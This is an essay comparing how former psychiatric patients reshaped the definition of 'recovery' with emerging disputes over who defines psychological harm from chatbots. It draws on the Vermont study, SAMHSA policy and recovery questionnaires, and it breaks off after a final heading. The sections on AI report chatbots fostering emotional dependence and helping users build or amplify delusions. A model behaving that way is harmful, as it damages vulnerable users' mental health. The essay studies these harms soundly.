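# Does the psychiatric survivor movement's fight over defining recovery offer a precedent for users defining psychological harm from AI?

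## What is being compared, and what a definition decides

The psychiatric survivor movement is a loose alliance of current and former psychiatric patients who, from the 1970s, challenged psychiatrists' authority over their treatment and over the words for their condition, including "recovery". A woman who has heard voices for years may expect to go on hearing them but have a job, friends and a way of living with the voices. By the usual clinical standard she has not recovered, because she still has a symptom. Many people in the Hearing Voices Movement, a related network of voice-hearers and their allies, would say that she has. *Emerging Perspectives From the Hearing Voices Movement* (Corstens, Longden and colleagues, 2014) lists among the movement's principles that voice-hearers should define the experience for themselves, and that accepting voices may help recovery more than constantly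 suppressing them. *Engines of alternative objectivity*, a study of the same network, describes the network's end goal as being able to say "I hear voices and I'm happy about it".

A similar dispute has begun over conversational AI, which includes general chatbots such as ChatGPT and companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which some people use as friends or partners. Suppose a man talks to a companion chatbot every evening, calls it his partner, and grieves when an update changes its manner. Has he been harmed? In an American Psychological Association survey, 36% of psychologists said patients were developing some dependency on a chatbot, and 15% reported distorted thinking or delusions in patients. But in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) suggest that falling in love with a chatbot may be an appropriate response to a product its makers designed to win affection.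 They point out that nobody treats a viewer who mourns a film character as ill. Companies, clinicians, researchers and legislators are now writing the definitions that will settle such cases, and the users affected seldom have a vote.

### The terms

In *Empirical evidence about recovery and mental health*, Slade and Longden (2015) distinguish clinical recovery from personal recovery. Clinical recovery, which comes from professional research and practice, is a state that a person either has or has not reached. A clinician judges it by criteria that are the same for everyone. One widely used version requires full remission of symptoms, work or study at least part-time, living without supervision by informal carers, and having friends to do things with, all sustained for two years. Personal recovery, which comes from the service user and survivor movement, is a process that differs from person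 to person and is judged by the person living it. According to Slade and Longden, the most widely cited definition is Bill Anthony's from 1993, which describes recovery as "a way of living a satisfying, hopeful, and contributing life", even within the limits that illness imposes.

*Recovery Constructs and the Continued Debate That Limits Consumer Recovery*, an essay by a woman who has been a psychiatric inpatient, defends the idea of personal recovery, meaning a self-directed, meaningful life whether or not symptoms persist. It argues that personal recovery is not just a fallback for people whose symptoms never went away. The writer's own acute symptoms eased, but she still had to rebuild her relationships and her roles at home and at work.

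A service user is anyone who uses or has used mental health services, willingly or not. "Consumer" and "survivor" are more political terms. Consumers mostly want to reform services, while survivors mostly oppose psychiatry's authority or its use of force. The National Survivor User Network (NSUN), a British charity, asked people with lived experience (first-hand experience of a condition, a service or a harm) to define such words, and their answers conflicted. In NSUN's *The language of the mental health lived experience landscape* (2024), one respondent defines a survivor as somebody who got through mental health services, another as somebody who lived through anything very difficult. One calls "service user" an "awful term". One describes recovery as a journey, while another says it is not possible. Service users therefore never had a single definition of recovery for psychiatrists to adopt,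 and there is little reason to expect chatbot users to agree on a single definition of harm.

On the AI side, emotional dependence is the broad term for a user's attachment to an AI system when somebody says the attachment is harming the user. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has its own category, "emotional reliance". AI-associated delusions are delusional beliefs that form or grow during sustained chatbot use. The press often calls them "AI psychosis". *Playing with the dials of belief* (2026) describes them as fixed false beliefs that user and chatbot construct together, often without the disorganised thinking and other symptoms of a psychotic disorder. Such cases are presumably infrequent, but this is a guess because there are no epidemiological studies.

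An affected user is a person who has talked to a chatbot and whose mental state or relationships may have changed as a result. Relatives are a separate group because their accounts can differ from users' own. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of harm, 95 from affected users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Loss of insight, roughly the inability to see that something is wrong with one's own beliefs, was 37.9 percentage points more common in the second-hand reports. Perhaps people in the grip of a delusion cannot report it, or perhaps relatives write in about the worst cases. Morrin and colleagues allow for both explanations. The first would mean that users' own accounts need checking against somebody else's, while the second would give no reason to trust users less.

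### Four things people do with a definition

Whoever writes a definition names an experience, decides what others will measure, sets the point at which someone acts, and assigns responsibility. Both disputes involve all four.

Psychiatry's older word for a long illness was "chronic", and the essay on recovery constructs describes how the idea of chronicity took hope away from patients. The movement called the same years, with the same symptoms, recovery. With chatbots, by contrast, new names have mostly described users' experiences as illness. Nielsen and Osler complain that "AI psychosis" now covers the worsening of an old condition as well as a first breakdown, and a romance with a chatbot as well as a belief that it relays messages from angels. They criticise one published definition that would include any adverse psychological symptom after intense or prolonged use. Under that definition,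 a user whose worry and insomnia got worse would have "psychosis" without any loss of contact with reality. They worry that users who fear the label will keep quiet in front of the relatives and clinicians best placed to help. *Governance-ready AI in mental health* (2026) proposes another name, "synthetic attachment harm", for what may follow from emotionally significant bonds with systems that simulate care. The term is provisional, but it already links attachment to harm, and a contented user would dispute that link.

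Different definitions can lead researchers to very different counts. *The Importance of Considering Personal Recovery for Eating Disorders* (2026) applied a personal and a clinical standard to the same sample of people with experience of an eating disorder. In that sample, 52.1% had recovered by the personal standard, and 22.6% were in partial remission by the clinical one. Of those who identified as personally recovered, 63.9% did not meet the clinical criteria.

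Measurement of chatbot dependence is less settled. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, found that researchers either adapt scales for addiction to social media, smartphones or the internet, or write their own. Some of the scales they write themselves may confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence, such as relying on a chatbot for schoolwork. Others measure strong attachment but no sign of dependence, so the man with the companion chatbot could score high on one without being dependent in any ordinary sense. One study in the review used its researchers' own questionnaire and found light to moderate dependence in 76% of 1,000 users, but a different questionnaire could have produced a very different figure.

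A threshold for recovery matters most to the people who fall short of it. Two months into the seven-month hospital stay described in the recovery essay, the writer asked to go home because her acute symptoms had eased. Her psychiatrist refused because she seemed to have no relationship with anyone or anything. A broader idea of recovery can therefore restrict a patient more than a narrow one, since the psychiatrist looked past her symptoms to her life and on that basis kept her in for five more months. She came to think those months were crucial, but left open whether a hospital was the right place to spend them. Welfare offices need thresholds too. Slade and Longden were responding to a literature review for Australia's disability insurance scheme, which requires an impairment that is permanent or likely to be so. They hold that the person concerned is the final judge of recovery, and they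 admit that this is inconvenient for officials who allocate money on expert advice.

Any threshold is hard to find for chatbots. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Reliance to Overreliance* that the line is fairly clear when people take practical advice from an AI system, because reliance becomes overreliance when the user accepts a wrong output. Emotional support has no wrong answer of that sort, and a line based on intensity would require somebody to decide how much comfort is too much. Nguyen and colleagues instead count emotional reliance as overreliance when it becomes compulsive or exclusive or reduces the user's autonomy, and they classify harm separately. Their annotators read 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, and found signs of overreliance in 63.2% and observable harm in 10.5%. A company that intervened at the first sign of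 overreliance would interrupt about six conversations in ten. One that waited for visible harm would intervene in about one in ten and would miss any harm that did not show in what the user typed. Nguyen and colleagues favour graduated responses to patterns that recur and compound.

A definition of recovery also decides whose problem it is when someone doesn't recover. *Mental Health Recovery in Social Psychiatric Policies* describes clinical recovery as including prolonged employment in a competitive labour market but ignoring economic and social structures. A former patient in a town without jobs can therefore fail to recover because there is no work, and the failure is treated as hers. Personal recovery protects her only partly, because personal responsibility is one of its themes.

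The term "AI-induced psychosis" implies that the product caused the psychosis. Nielsen and Osler doubt this causal claim and liken its crudest form to talk of "job loss psychosis", but they concede that a provocative label may be one of the few tools for holding companies to account. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2026), an expert observes that nobody reasonably blames radio or television for delusions about them, but adds that a chatbot, unlike a television, really does talk to you. There are also positions between blaming the machine and blaming the user. *Characterizing the spiral* (2026) summarises a typology in which the chatbot may set off a new delusion, amplify an existing one, help to write it, or merely be its subject. A company seems far more answerable for a delusion that its product helped to write than for one that is only about the product. The word "dependence"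 directs attention to the user's behaviour rather than the product's design.

### Degrees of participation

People can have more or less say in a definition, and the best-known scale of participation comes from city planning. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) ranked residents' part in American federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods on eight rungs. The lowest is manipulation, in which officials put people on committees to engineer their support. The next is therapy, in which experts, including psychiatrists, try to cure the participants instead of addressing the problem. Arnstein's example is a father whose baby died after a hospital doctor sent them home. He complained to a local agency, and its board invited him to childcare sessions for parents. She calls the middle rungs of informing, consultation and placation tokenism, because residents may hear and speak but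 officials still decide. Residents hold power themselves only on the top three rungs: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

For definitions of illness and harm, four degrees are enough.

| Degree | What affected people do | Nearest rungs on Arnstein's ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying data | Fill in forms or hand over conversations, which others classify | Consultation, at its weakest |
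| Being consulted | Comment or advise on a definition; others may ignore them | Consultation, placation |
| Sharing decisions | Negotiate the definition, which neither side can change alone | Partnership |
| Controlling decisions | Hold a majority or the final word | Delegated power, citizen control |

Arnstein counted attitude surveys as consultation because they at least let people say what they want. Many studies of chatbot harm involve people less than that. Morrin and colleagues, for example, analysed reports submitted through a web form run by the Human Line Project, a support group, and pairs of clinicians judged whether each report described a delusion. The people who filled in the form supplied data, while the group's chief executive co-authored the paper, so a single project can involve different people to different degrees.

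Shared decisions are harder to verify, because institutions like to claim them. In mental health they are usually called co-production, which most of NSUN's respondents understand as an equal partnership from the start, though one calls it a concept "co-opted to do involvement only on the terms of those with the power". Arnstein's account of Philadelphia gives a better idea of what to look for, because it describes seats, money and a power to block, which an outsider can check. The city had written an application of more than 400 pages for federal money and wanted community leaders to endorse it. The leaders threatened a protest, won time to review the application, and replaced its section on participation with their own. Their organisation gained five of eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for staff and running costs, and the right to hold up any plan until the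 two sides had negotiated their differences. The city council kept a final veto.

Arnstein herself called the ladder a simplification. Neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc, and a job inside the institution may belong on any rung, since officials can hire a critic for her skills or to keep her quiet. Health policymakers still adopted the ladder. In *The snakes and ladders of user involvement*, Tritter and McCallum (2006) criticise its use in health policy and describe it as having been a touchstone for 35 years. Another limit is that the ladder ranks how much power people have over a decision without assessing whether the decision was good.

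### What a precedent would require

Few writers have compared the two disputes directly. Research on recovery developed around psychiatric services, while Diel and colleagues' review of 119 articles found that research on chatbot harm is spread across separate fields with partly independent terms and methods. Anyone making the comparison therefore has to draw on bodies of research that mostly don't refer to each other. In JMIR's *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, respondents repeatedly asked that clinicians, patients and carers be "in the room" when standards are written, a demand similar to the survivor movement's. But similarity alone doesn't make one dispute a precedent for the other. A precedent has to pass three tests.

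For recovery to be a precedent, users' participation must have changed the definition, not just accompanied a change that was coming anyway. Whether it did is less obvious than it sounds. The essay on constructs of recovery traces the modern idea to both the movement and long-term studies of patients, and Slade and Longden cite such studies in which more than half of people with schizophrenia recovered. Professionals might have revised their pessimism on that evidence alone. We should therefore look for some part of the definition that is there because users put it there.

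For a precedent to apply, the means the earlier group used must also be available to the later one. Philadelphia's residents shared a neighbourhood, and the city wanted their endorsement. Psychiatric patients shared wards, and later dealt with public services whose policies a government could rewrite. Chatbot users may never meet one another, and a private company may set the definition that applies to them.

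Finally, the result must be worth having. An institution can adopt a movement's language without the change of power that the movement wanted, which is called co-optation. According to Slade and Longden, national mental health policies from Australia to the United States use "recovery" to mean personal recovery. That looks like a victory, but one of NSUN's respondents describes recovery as "something that mental health services want me to do for good stats". Chatbot users could also win the argument over a word without gaining the power they wanted.

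## How former patients gave recovery a second meaning

In the early 1970s, small groups of former psychiatric patients began to meet in American churches and living rooms. The Insane Liberation Front started in Portland, Oregon, in 1970, and groups in New York, Boston and San Francisco followed within two years. UCLA's *Clients Speak for Themselves* (2021) describes how local founders, including Judi Chamberlin in Boston and Sally Zinman in Florida, made contact with each other and built state and national networks. Reporters were curious about the movement. In Mad in America's *The History and Future of Our Psychiatric Survivor Movement*, a man who had received electroshock at Bellevue Hospital when he was six recalls joining a protest there and appearing on talk radio with Chamberlin within weeks.

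Most of the groups came to exclude professionals. Their central practice was consciousness-raising, borrowed from the women's movement, in which members told one another their life stories and looked for what the stories had in common. A man who had taken his anger at the hospital for a symptom could hear ten others describe the same anger and begin to think it was justified, which was harder with a psychiatrist in the room. The groups also found that the few non-patients in a mixed group tended to become its leaders and steer it towards modest reforms. About fifty people attended the first national conference, in Detroit in 1973, which a sympathetic psychology professor had helped to arrange. They rejected his proposed title, "The Rights of the Mentally Disabled", as stigmatising, and from 1976 the conference admitted only patients and former patients.

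The US Surgeon General's 1999 report on mental health, in its *Overview of Consumer and Family Movements*, calls Chamberlin's book *On Our Own* (1978) a benchmark and credits it with bringing many readers into the movement. Chamberlin objected to how psychiatrists had interpreted her unhappiness. Adame (2006), in *Recovered Voices, Recovered Lives*, quotes her complaint that nobody, herself included, had considered that her depression "might be telling me something about my own life". If she was right, a treatment that only removed the depression would have ignored what she could learn from it. But the book was mainly about control. Chamberlin wanted patients to run their own services as alternatives to psychiatric treatment, and she had not written a definition of recovery that a health department could adopt.

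### Public money and two splits

Officials were slow to take notice of former patients' groups. The President's Commission on Mental Health, which reported in 1978, had one former patient among its twenty members, but she had never worked with an ex-patient group. Activists packed the Commission's public hearings instead, and the Commission acknowledged in its final report that groups like theirs were forming all over the country. Soon afterwards the Community Support Program, a small division of the National Institute of Mental Health, began to hold conferences on care outside hospitals. Former patients insisted on attending, and although professionals far outnumbered them, the Program's officials came to accept that patient-run services needed funding.

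The money helped to split the movement. In June 1985 the Program paid for a conference of "consumers" in Baltimore, and two months later the ex-patients' own annual conference met for the last time. Two rival national organisations emerged. The one that became the National Association of Psychiatric Survivors opposed all involuntary treatment, while the National Mental Health Consumers' Association wanted better services. Survivors disliked the word "consumer" because it implied a freedom to go elsewhere that psychiatric patients, who could be committed to a hospital, did not always have. Both organisations eventually folded, but the disagreement continued. It also gave officials a choice of whom to consult, and consumers were easier to work with.

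Patients' relatives had meanwhile built their own movement. The National Alliance for the Mentally Ill (NAMI) began in 1979 with a few families in Madison, Wisconsin, and had 208,000 members twenty years later. Its founders were angry, with good reason, that hospitals had discharged their adult children into their care without preparing them, and that a theory then in fashion blamed schizophrenia on cold mothers. NAMI promoted a biological account of mental illness, under which parents were not to blame. Many ex-patients rejected that account because psychiatrists used it to justify drugs they did not want. NAMI also favoured wider powers to commit people, while survivors wanted to abolish those powers. A mother who watched her son deteriorate may describe that month differently from the son, who spent it on a locked ward, and both may be telling the truth.

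Congress later made federal mental health grants conditional on each state having a planning council that included both consumers and families. Former patients on these councils therefore served alongside family members who often disagreed with them about what patients needed.

### A definition that made room for symptoms

Patricia Deegan's *Recovery* (1988), a personal story, did more than any other text to give recovery its second meaning. Deegan, a psychologist who was diagnosed with schizophrenia as a teenager, compared her life with that of a man who had broken his neck. Both at first refused to believe that their lives had changed, and then gave up. He spent fourteen years watching soap operas in the day rooms of institutions. She sat for months in her family's living room, smoking until it was late enough to go to bed. Once, when somebody asked her to help knead bread dough, she stared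 at it, went back to her chair and wept.

They could not remember when things changed, but they remembered people who had not given up on them. They began with small acts. He shaved and tried to read a book, and she went shopping on Wednesdays. In time he learned to drive, and she got a part-time job and took charge of her own medication.

Deegan used the two stories to separate rehabilitation, which services offer, from recovery, which disabled people do themselves. Even the best programme will fail if a person can't face the bus ride to it. She wrote that recovery does not mean cure, and that hers and the paralysed man's was "marked by an ever-deepening acceptance of our limitations". His story is essential to the argument because nobody would insist that his spinal cord must heal before he can say that he has his life back, so it is hard to justify insisting that her symptoms must go first.

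She also demanded that programmes let people fail, come back and pick up where they left off, and that they employ disabled staff. She thought the usual American ideals of competition and self-sufficiency were oppressive for people who relapse often, for whom "independent living" might mean loneliness in a rooming house. She wanted shared housing and cooperative workplaces as alternatives.

Anthony (1993), in *Recovery from Mental Illness*, turned testimony of this kind into a goal for public services. William Anthony directed the Center for Psychiatric Rehabilitation at Boston University and wrote as a professional. He acknowledged that recovery had so far appeared mostly in the writings of "consumers/survivors/clents", citing six of these, including Deegan's article, and that nobody had researched the process. His definition, a hopeful and contributing life within whatever limits the illness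 sets, keeps Deegan's main point, and he too used the comparison with paraplegia. He also repeated some of the survivors' complaint, writing that people may have to recover from the harm that treatment settings do and from having had few chances to decide for themselves. Adame, who interviewed four survivors, found the same idea expressed more bluntly as recovery from the mental health system.

Anthony made the idea easy to adopt. He wrote that accepting it did not commit anyone to a theory of what causes mental illness, or to a position for or against medical treatment. A NAMI parent and a survivor who refused drugs could therefore both use the word. He also presented recovery as a guiding vision for services that health departments already recognised, such as treatment, case management and rehabilitation, so a department could adopt it without closing any of them. But his definition did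 not include the survivors' main demand, an end to forced treatment.

Former patients disagreed about whether a recovered person still has an illness. Some objected to the comparison with paraplegia because a severed spinal cord is a permanent injury, and they did not want anyone to think of them as permanently ill. They argued that people with enough support and control over their own decisions could recover from the mental illness itself.

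### The Vermont study

Psychiatrists could discount a story like Deegan's by doubting the diagnosis. The third edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-III, described full recovery from schizophrenia as so rare that some clinicians would question whether the patient had ever had it. By that reasoning, no recovered patient could count as a counterexample, because recovery suggested a misdiagnosis. Anthony complained that people who had recovered were dismissed as aberrations or even frauds.

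*The Vermont Longitudinal Study of Persons With Severe Mental Illness, I* (Harding, Brooks and colleagues, 1987) followed 269 patients from the back wards of Vermont State Hospital. In the 1950s they had been ill for sixteen years on average and had spent the last six continuously in hospital. Chlorpromazine, then a new drug, had not helped them enough for discharge. A clinical team gave them a rehabilitation programme, then went with them into the community, opened halfway houses and found them jobs. In 1965, 70% were out of hospital, but many were isolated and the researchers expected them to need support indefinitely.

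The researchers set aside 22 of the 269 people because they had organic disorders. In the early 1980s they interviewed 168 of the other 247. Of the rest, 61 had died, 11 refused to take part and 7 could not be found. Interviewers who had not seen the hospital records met each person twice, about a week apart, and people who knew the person well checked the answers.

For a second paper, *The Vermont Longitudinal Study of Persons With Severe Mental Illness, II*, two researchers used the old hospital notes to rediagnose everyone under DSM-III's stricter criteria, without seeing the original diagnoses or knowing how the patients had fared. They judged that 118 had met the criteria for schizophrenia, and 82 of them were among those interviewed.

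| At follow-up | All interviewed, without organic disorders (168) | Those with DSM-III schizophrenia (82) |
|---|---|---|
| Not in hospital in the past year | 83% | 82% |
| Slight or no symptoms | 72% | 68% |
| Saw friends every week or two | 66% | 61% |
| Moderately to very full life | 76% | 73% |
| Employed in the past year | 47% | 40% |

Good outcomes were still common under the stricter diagnosis. Of the 82 people who met it, 68% no longer showed any sign of schizophrenia, and 45% had no psychiatric symptoms.

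The study has weaknesses. The rediagnosis relied on paper records, and the two raters agreed only modestly at first, though they did better in a second trial. Only surviving patients could be interviewed, and 40% of those whose housing was known were in boarding homes. There was also no control group, because the programme had taken in all of the hospital's most severely ill third, apart from the elderly. Good outcomes might therefore reflect the programme, the passage of time or life in Vermont. The researchers later matched the group with patients in Maine who had not had such a programme. According to *The Maine and Vermont three-decade studies of serious mental illness. II* (1995), more of the Vermont patients were working and living independently for much of a twenty-year period. That suggests the programme helped, although other differences between the two states may have contributed.

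The Vermont findings mattered as much for coming from inside the psychiatric profession as for their numbers. In 1957 Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist whom many ex-patients admired, wrote an essay calling mental illness a myth. *Evolution of the Antipsychiatry Movement Into Mental Health Consumerism* recounts that at least six psychiatric journals rejected it, including the *American Journal of Psychiatry*. Thirty years later that journal published both Vermont papers, which used blind interviewers and standard scales. Ex-patients used such evidence, and one of their organisations publishes a collection of studies titled *Evidence That People Recover from Schizophrenia*. Research elsewhere supports the Vermont result. Davidson, O'Connell and colleagues report in *Recovery in Serious Mental Illness* that long-term studies around the world found partial to full recovery in 25% to 65% of each sample.

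But Harding and colleagues measured recovery mainly from an observer's standpoint, by symptoms and functioning. Their data could show that many people diagnosed with schizophrenia get well, and so that the diagnosis was no reason to abandon hope. Former patients, with help from the disability field, added something those data could not establish, which is that a woman who still hears voices can count as recovered. Professionals who were only revising their prognosis would not have needed that part of the definition.

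### What psychiatrists meant by remission

Professionals went on refining their own standard. In April 2003 a working group led by the psychiatrist Nancy Andreasen began to draft criteria for remission in schizophrenia, which it published in 2005. One version uses the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, on which a trained interviewer rates thirty symptoms from 1 (absent) to 7 (extreme). To be in remission, a patient must score 3 ("mild") or lower on every one of eight items, for at least six months:

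- delusions, unusual thought content and hallucinatory behaviour
- conceptual disorganisation, and mannerisms and posturing
- blunted affect, passive or apathetic social withdrawal, and lack of spontaneity and flow of conversation

The group considered requiring patients to have no symptoms at all but decided against it. It left out work, friendships and cognition because it thought too little was known to set thresholds for them. It reserved the word "recovery" for a longer and more demanding state that patients could reach only through remission. This differed from Anthony's view that major recovery may occur without complete relief from symptoms.

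Suppose a forty-year-old man has scored 2 on all eight items for seven months. He lives in a boarding home, last worked ten years ago and eats alone because he knows nobody in town. He would like company, so his isolation does not count as apathy. By the 2005 criteria, he is in remission. But he says his life is neither satisfying nor hopeful, so by Anthony's definition he has not recovered. A woman with a job, friends and frequent voices has recovered by Anthony's definition but is not in remission. Voices that come often but barely affect what she does rate a 4, and a single 4 rules out remission.

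Some psychiatrists saw the problem with the man's case and wrote to the journal that families and insurers would take "remission" to mean the illness had gone, when the patient might still be unemployed and alone. They suggested "symptomatic remission" instead. *Remission and recovery in schizophrenia* (2008) credits pressure from patients and their families with bringing in both "remission" and the idea of being "in" recovery, so remission was not only the doctors' word. Many patients wanted their doctors to acknowledge that symptoms can lift.

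### Recovery as federal policy

Former patients had some standing in Washington by the time the federal government took up the idea of recovery. State mental health departments were funding 567 self-help groups and agencies for patients and relatives in 1993, according to the *Overview of Consumer and Family Movements*. A later survey found paid posts for consumers in the central offices of 27 states. The federal Center for Mental Health Services appointed its first specialist in consumer affairs in 1995.

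In 2003 the President's New Freedom Commission on Mental Health called for "fundamentally reforming how mental health care is delivered in America", with recovery as the goal. Most of its 22 members were officials, clinicians and other professionals. One, Daniel Fisher, was a psychiatrist who had been a patient with a diagnosis of schizophrenia and who helped to run an ex-patient organisation. That was an advance on 1978, when the only former patient on the earlier President's Commission had no ties to the movement, but it was still only one seat. The 2003 definition of recovery let both sides keep their meaning. It said that for some people recovery meant living a fulfilling life despite a disability, and for others it meant that symptoms eased or disappeared.

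The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), the federal agency responsible for these services, went further towards the movement's version. In December 2004 it brought together more than 110 people, including consumers, relatives, service providers, researchers, officials and representatives of managed care companies, which control spending on treatment. The resulting consensus statement describes recovery as a journey of healing and transformation towards a meaningful life in a community of the person's choice. It lists ten components of recovery, starting with self-direction and including empowerment, peer support and hope. The core definition does not require symptoms to remit.

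Former patients had real influence on that text but did not control it. The agency chose the guests and issued the statement, and consumers were one group among many. Their role falls somewhere between consultation and shared decisions on the scale of participation set out earlier.

The movement did not get any change in the law on compulsion. A federal document described patients as directing their own recovery, but courts could still order them to take medication. The movement had also tried the courts. In 1975 seven patients at Boston State Hospital sued over forced medication, and they eventually won a limited right to refuse it, but most patients whose refusals went to a hearing still had to take the drugs. The official language of self-direction and individual responsibility also leaned towards the ideals of self-sufficiency that Deegan had criticised.

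SAMHSA later wanted one definition for both mental illness and addiction. After consulting people in recovery from each, it announced a working definition in 2011 that describes a process of change through which people improve their health and wellness, live a self-directed life and strive to reach their full potential. The definition kept "self-directed", but health is now one of four dimensions of recovery, and SAMHSA explains it as overcoming or managing one's disease or symptoms. Symptoms may have come back into the text partly because the definition had to suit both groups. As Davidson and colleagues point out, people in the tradition of Alcoholics Anonymous say they are "in recovery" when they have stopped using a substance and must guard against relapse. Deegan could recover while she still had schizophrenia, but few people in that tradition would say the same of someone who is still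 drinking heavily.

### Why officials listened

The independent groups did the most to shape the new meaning of recovery. Patients needed somewhere to compare experiences without professionals before they could write about them confidently, and professionals had largely ignored the subject. The timing supports this. Anthony traced the discussion to patients' writings that began in 1982, five years before the Vermont papers, so those papers cannot have started it.

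The disability field also deserves part of the credit. Rehabilitation specialists already accepted that a person could recover from a physical injury without a cure, and Deegan extended that idea to mental illness. Disability activists also led the campaign for the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. Ex-patients joined late, but the law's protections cover psychiatric disabilities.

Outcome data and professional allies made the idea respectable. Without Anthony, it might have stayed in newsletters and first-person articles. But he had interests of his own, since his vision gave a central place to the kind of service his centre studied and promoted. Public funding created jobs and seats for former patients, and made it easier for the more cooperative ones to fill them.

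Governments also had their own reason to want a new definition. They had emptied the large hospitals, and as Anthony observed, people living outside them needed homes, work and company as well as relief from symptoms. Departments now responsible for all of these needed a broader goal than symptom relief.

Cost also influenced which of the former patients' demands were adopted. In 2003 *Recovery Movement Gains Influence In Mental Health Programs*, in Psychiatric News, reported a discussion among three psychiatrists, one of whom worked for a managed-care company. He described a "convergence" between managed care and the recovery movement. At one site his company had replaced group homes and day treatment with rehabilitation and peer support, and he said that this saved money while patients functioned better. Former patients had wanted peer support for thirty years. Ending forced treatment would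 not have saved officials money in this way, and it would have taken away a power they wanted to keep.

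## What happened when recovery became a measured outcome

Governments that had made recovery the goal of their mental health services needed a way to tell whether the services were achieving it. But in 2003 Psychiatric News reported that an American research team studying what helps and hinders recovery had refused to develop a standard measure. Team members feared that officials would eventually use one to cut off people's access to public services. They also saw recovery as an individual process rather than a fixed state, and they knew of no adequately tested scale.

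Other researchers went ahead, but they had difficulty because personal recovery depends on each person's own judgement, while a scale uses the same statements for everybody and adds up the answers. One woman may feel that she has recovered when she can paint again, and another when her children come home to live with her, so the scale needs statements that suit them both.

### Who wrote the statements and who could delete them

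The Questionnaire about the Process of Recovery (QPR), one of the most widely used scales of personal recovery, came out of a collaboration in the north-west of England. Service-user researchers led the first stage, a set of interviews about recovering from psychosis. Interviewees talked about rebuilding their lives and themselves, and about hoping for a better future. The team wrote 25 statements from these themes, tested them on 126 people with experience of psychosis, and settled on 22. Respondents score each one from 0 (disagree strongly) to 4 (agree strongly). According to *An Asian study on clinical and psychological factors associated with personal recovery*, the team had two service-user researchers and consulted a steering committee of ten service users at each stage.

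Neil, Pitt and colleagues, who developed the scale, set out the service users' conditions for its use in *The Process of Recovery Questionnaire (the QPR)*. Staff should explain why they are asking, obtain consent, never give the form to anyone in crisis and, where possible, have someone there to talk over whatever comes up. The service users wanted staff to use the answers to start a conversation about the person's own goals, not just add up a total. Respondents are told on the form that some of the statements may not matter to them. In *Working together* (Neil, Price and colleagues, 2013), service users and researchers looked back on the collaboration and concluded that each side had made its own contributions.

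The developers later reanalysed the scale with new data and cut it to 15 statements, using factor analysis, which finds items whose answers rise and fall together. An independent team, Williams, Leamy and colleagues (2015), then tested both versions in *Psychometric evaluation of the Questionnaire about the Process of Recovery (QPR)*. They used answers from 88 people in South London with various diagnoses and 399 people with psychosis in South London and Gloucestershire. On a measure of consistency where 1 is perfect, the 15 statements scored 0.89, but the longer version's five-statement subscale on relationships with others scored only 0.49. Williams and colleagues recommended the short version, partly because service users dislike long forms.

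The short version leaves out seven statements, which concern:

- having access to independent support
- weighing up the pros and cons of psychiatric treatment
- becoming more sensitive towards others
- feeling better for meeting people with similar experiences
- having helped to challenge other people's views about getting better
- making sense of distressing experiences
- realising that some professionals' views are not the only way of looking at things

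Former patients had built their movement by meeting one another, comparing experiences and questioning what psychiatrists told them, but none of the 15 remaining statements mentions treatment, professionals or other patients.

This could have happened without anyone intending it. An item does well in factor analysis if the people who agree with it also tend to agree with the other items. A man who is doing well may trust his psychiatrist completely, and a man in despair may have stopped believing professionals, so a statement about professionals' views adds little to a common score, however much it mattered to the people who wanted it included. Some of the seven removed statements also had ordinary faults. Respondents found the reference to "some" professionals confusing, and the statement about meeting people with similar experiences had a loading of only 0.26. But the statements about independent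 support and making sense of distress were removed despite acceptable loadings (0.53 and 0.62) in the independent test. *Development and Evaluation of a Swedish Short Version of the Questionnaire* describes a similar cut that a Swedish team made later.

Diana Rose, a researcher at King's College London who has used mental health services herself, wanted service users to control the deletions too. In *Participatory research*, Rose (2018) complains that most "patient-reported" measures are called that only because patients fill them in, while clinicians and researchers choose the questions. Her team's alternative, VOICE (Views on Inpatient Care), is a scale for judging care on a psychiatric ward rather than recovery. It still shows how much of the work of developing a measure service users can do themselves.

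The team began with four focus groups of people who had been inpatients in the previous two years. Each group met twice, away from hospital premises. Both facilitators had used mental health services, one as a detained patient, and told the participants so. They analysed the first discussions, took their analysis back to the groups for correction, and then drafted the questionnaire. *VOICE* (Evans, Rose and colleagues, 2012) reports that the researchers started with 34 statements and removed 12 that were less relevant or duplicated others. Two panels of former inpatients, one from the focus groups and one of newcomers, checked the draft and changed some wording. Current inpatients then tried it out, and the researchers removed one more duplicate. The team did statistical testing last and removed two statements with poor reliability.

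| | QPR | VOICE |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Personal recovery | Care on a psychiatric ward |
| Who wrote the statements | A mixed team with two service-user researchers | Service-user researchers |
| Who checked them | A committee of ten service users | The focus groups and two panels of former inpatients |
| Statements at each stage | 25, 22, 15 | 34, 22, 21, 19 |
| Removed after statistical analysis | 10 of 25 | 2 of 34 |

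The developers of a later English scale, Recovering Quality of Life, chose an arrangement in between, leaving the final decisions to a group of eighteen people, six of them service users.

*Experience of Inpatient Mental Health Care* (Bakolis, Gupta and Wykes, 2022) compared VOICE, whose statements service users controlled, with a conventional 33-item satisfaction scale. The conventional scale covers office procedures, the look of the building and ease of parking, although more than half of the patients in the study were on the ward against their will. VOICE has statements about feeling safe, respect for the patient's ethnic background, and staff who hand out medication instead of talking. Sixteen wards received staff training in therapeutic activities, in random order, and 1,058 patients rated their care either before or after it. Ratings on VOICE improved by 0.29 of a standard deviation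 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.54), while the conventional scale showed no statistically significant change.

Bakolis and colleagues conclude that VOICE captured patients' views better, but their results don't fully support this. The conventional scale's estimate was nearly the same, at 0.24, and missed significance only because its interval was wider. The two totals also correlated strongly. A safer conclusion is that service users produced a scale at least as good as the professionals' one, with 14 fewer items and questions that patients thought more important.

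Rose acknowledges that nurses and social workers chose patients for the focus groups and left out those they considered too vulnerable or chaotic, who had probably experienced the most coercion. She also notes that both facilitators were white, in a city where psychiatric wards hold a disproportionate number of Black patients. When the team showed VOICE to a local user group, most people liked it, but one called it "simplistic" and thought it treated service users as stupid.

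### What the scores have to do with symptoms

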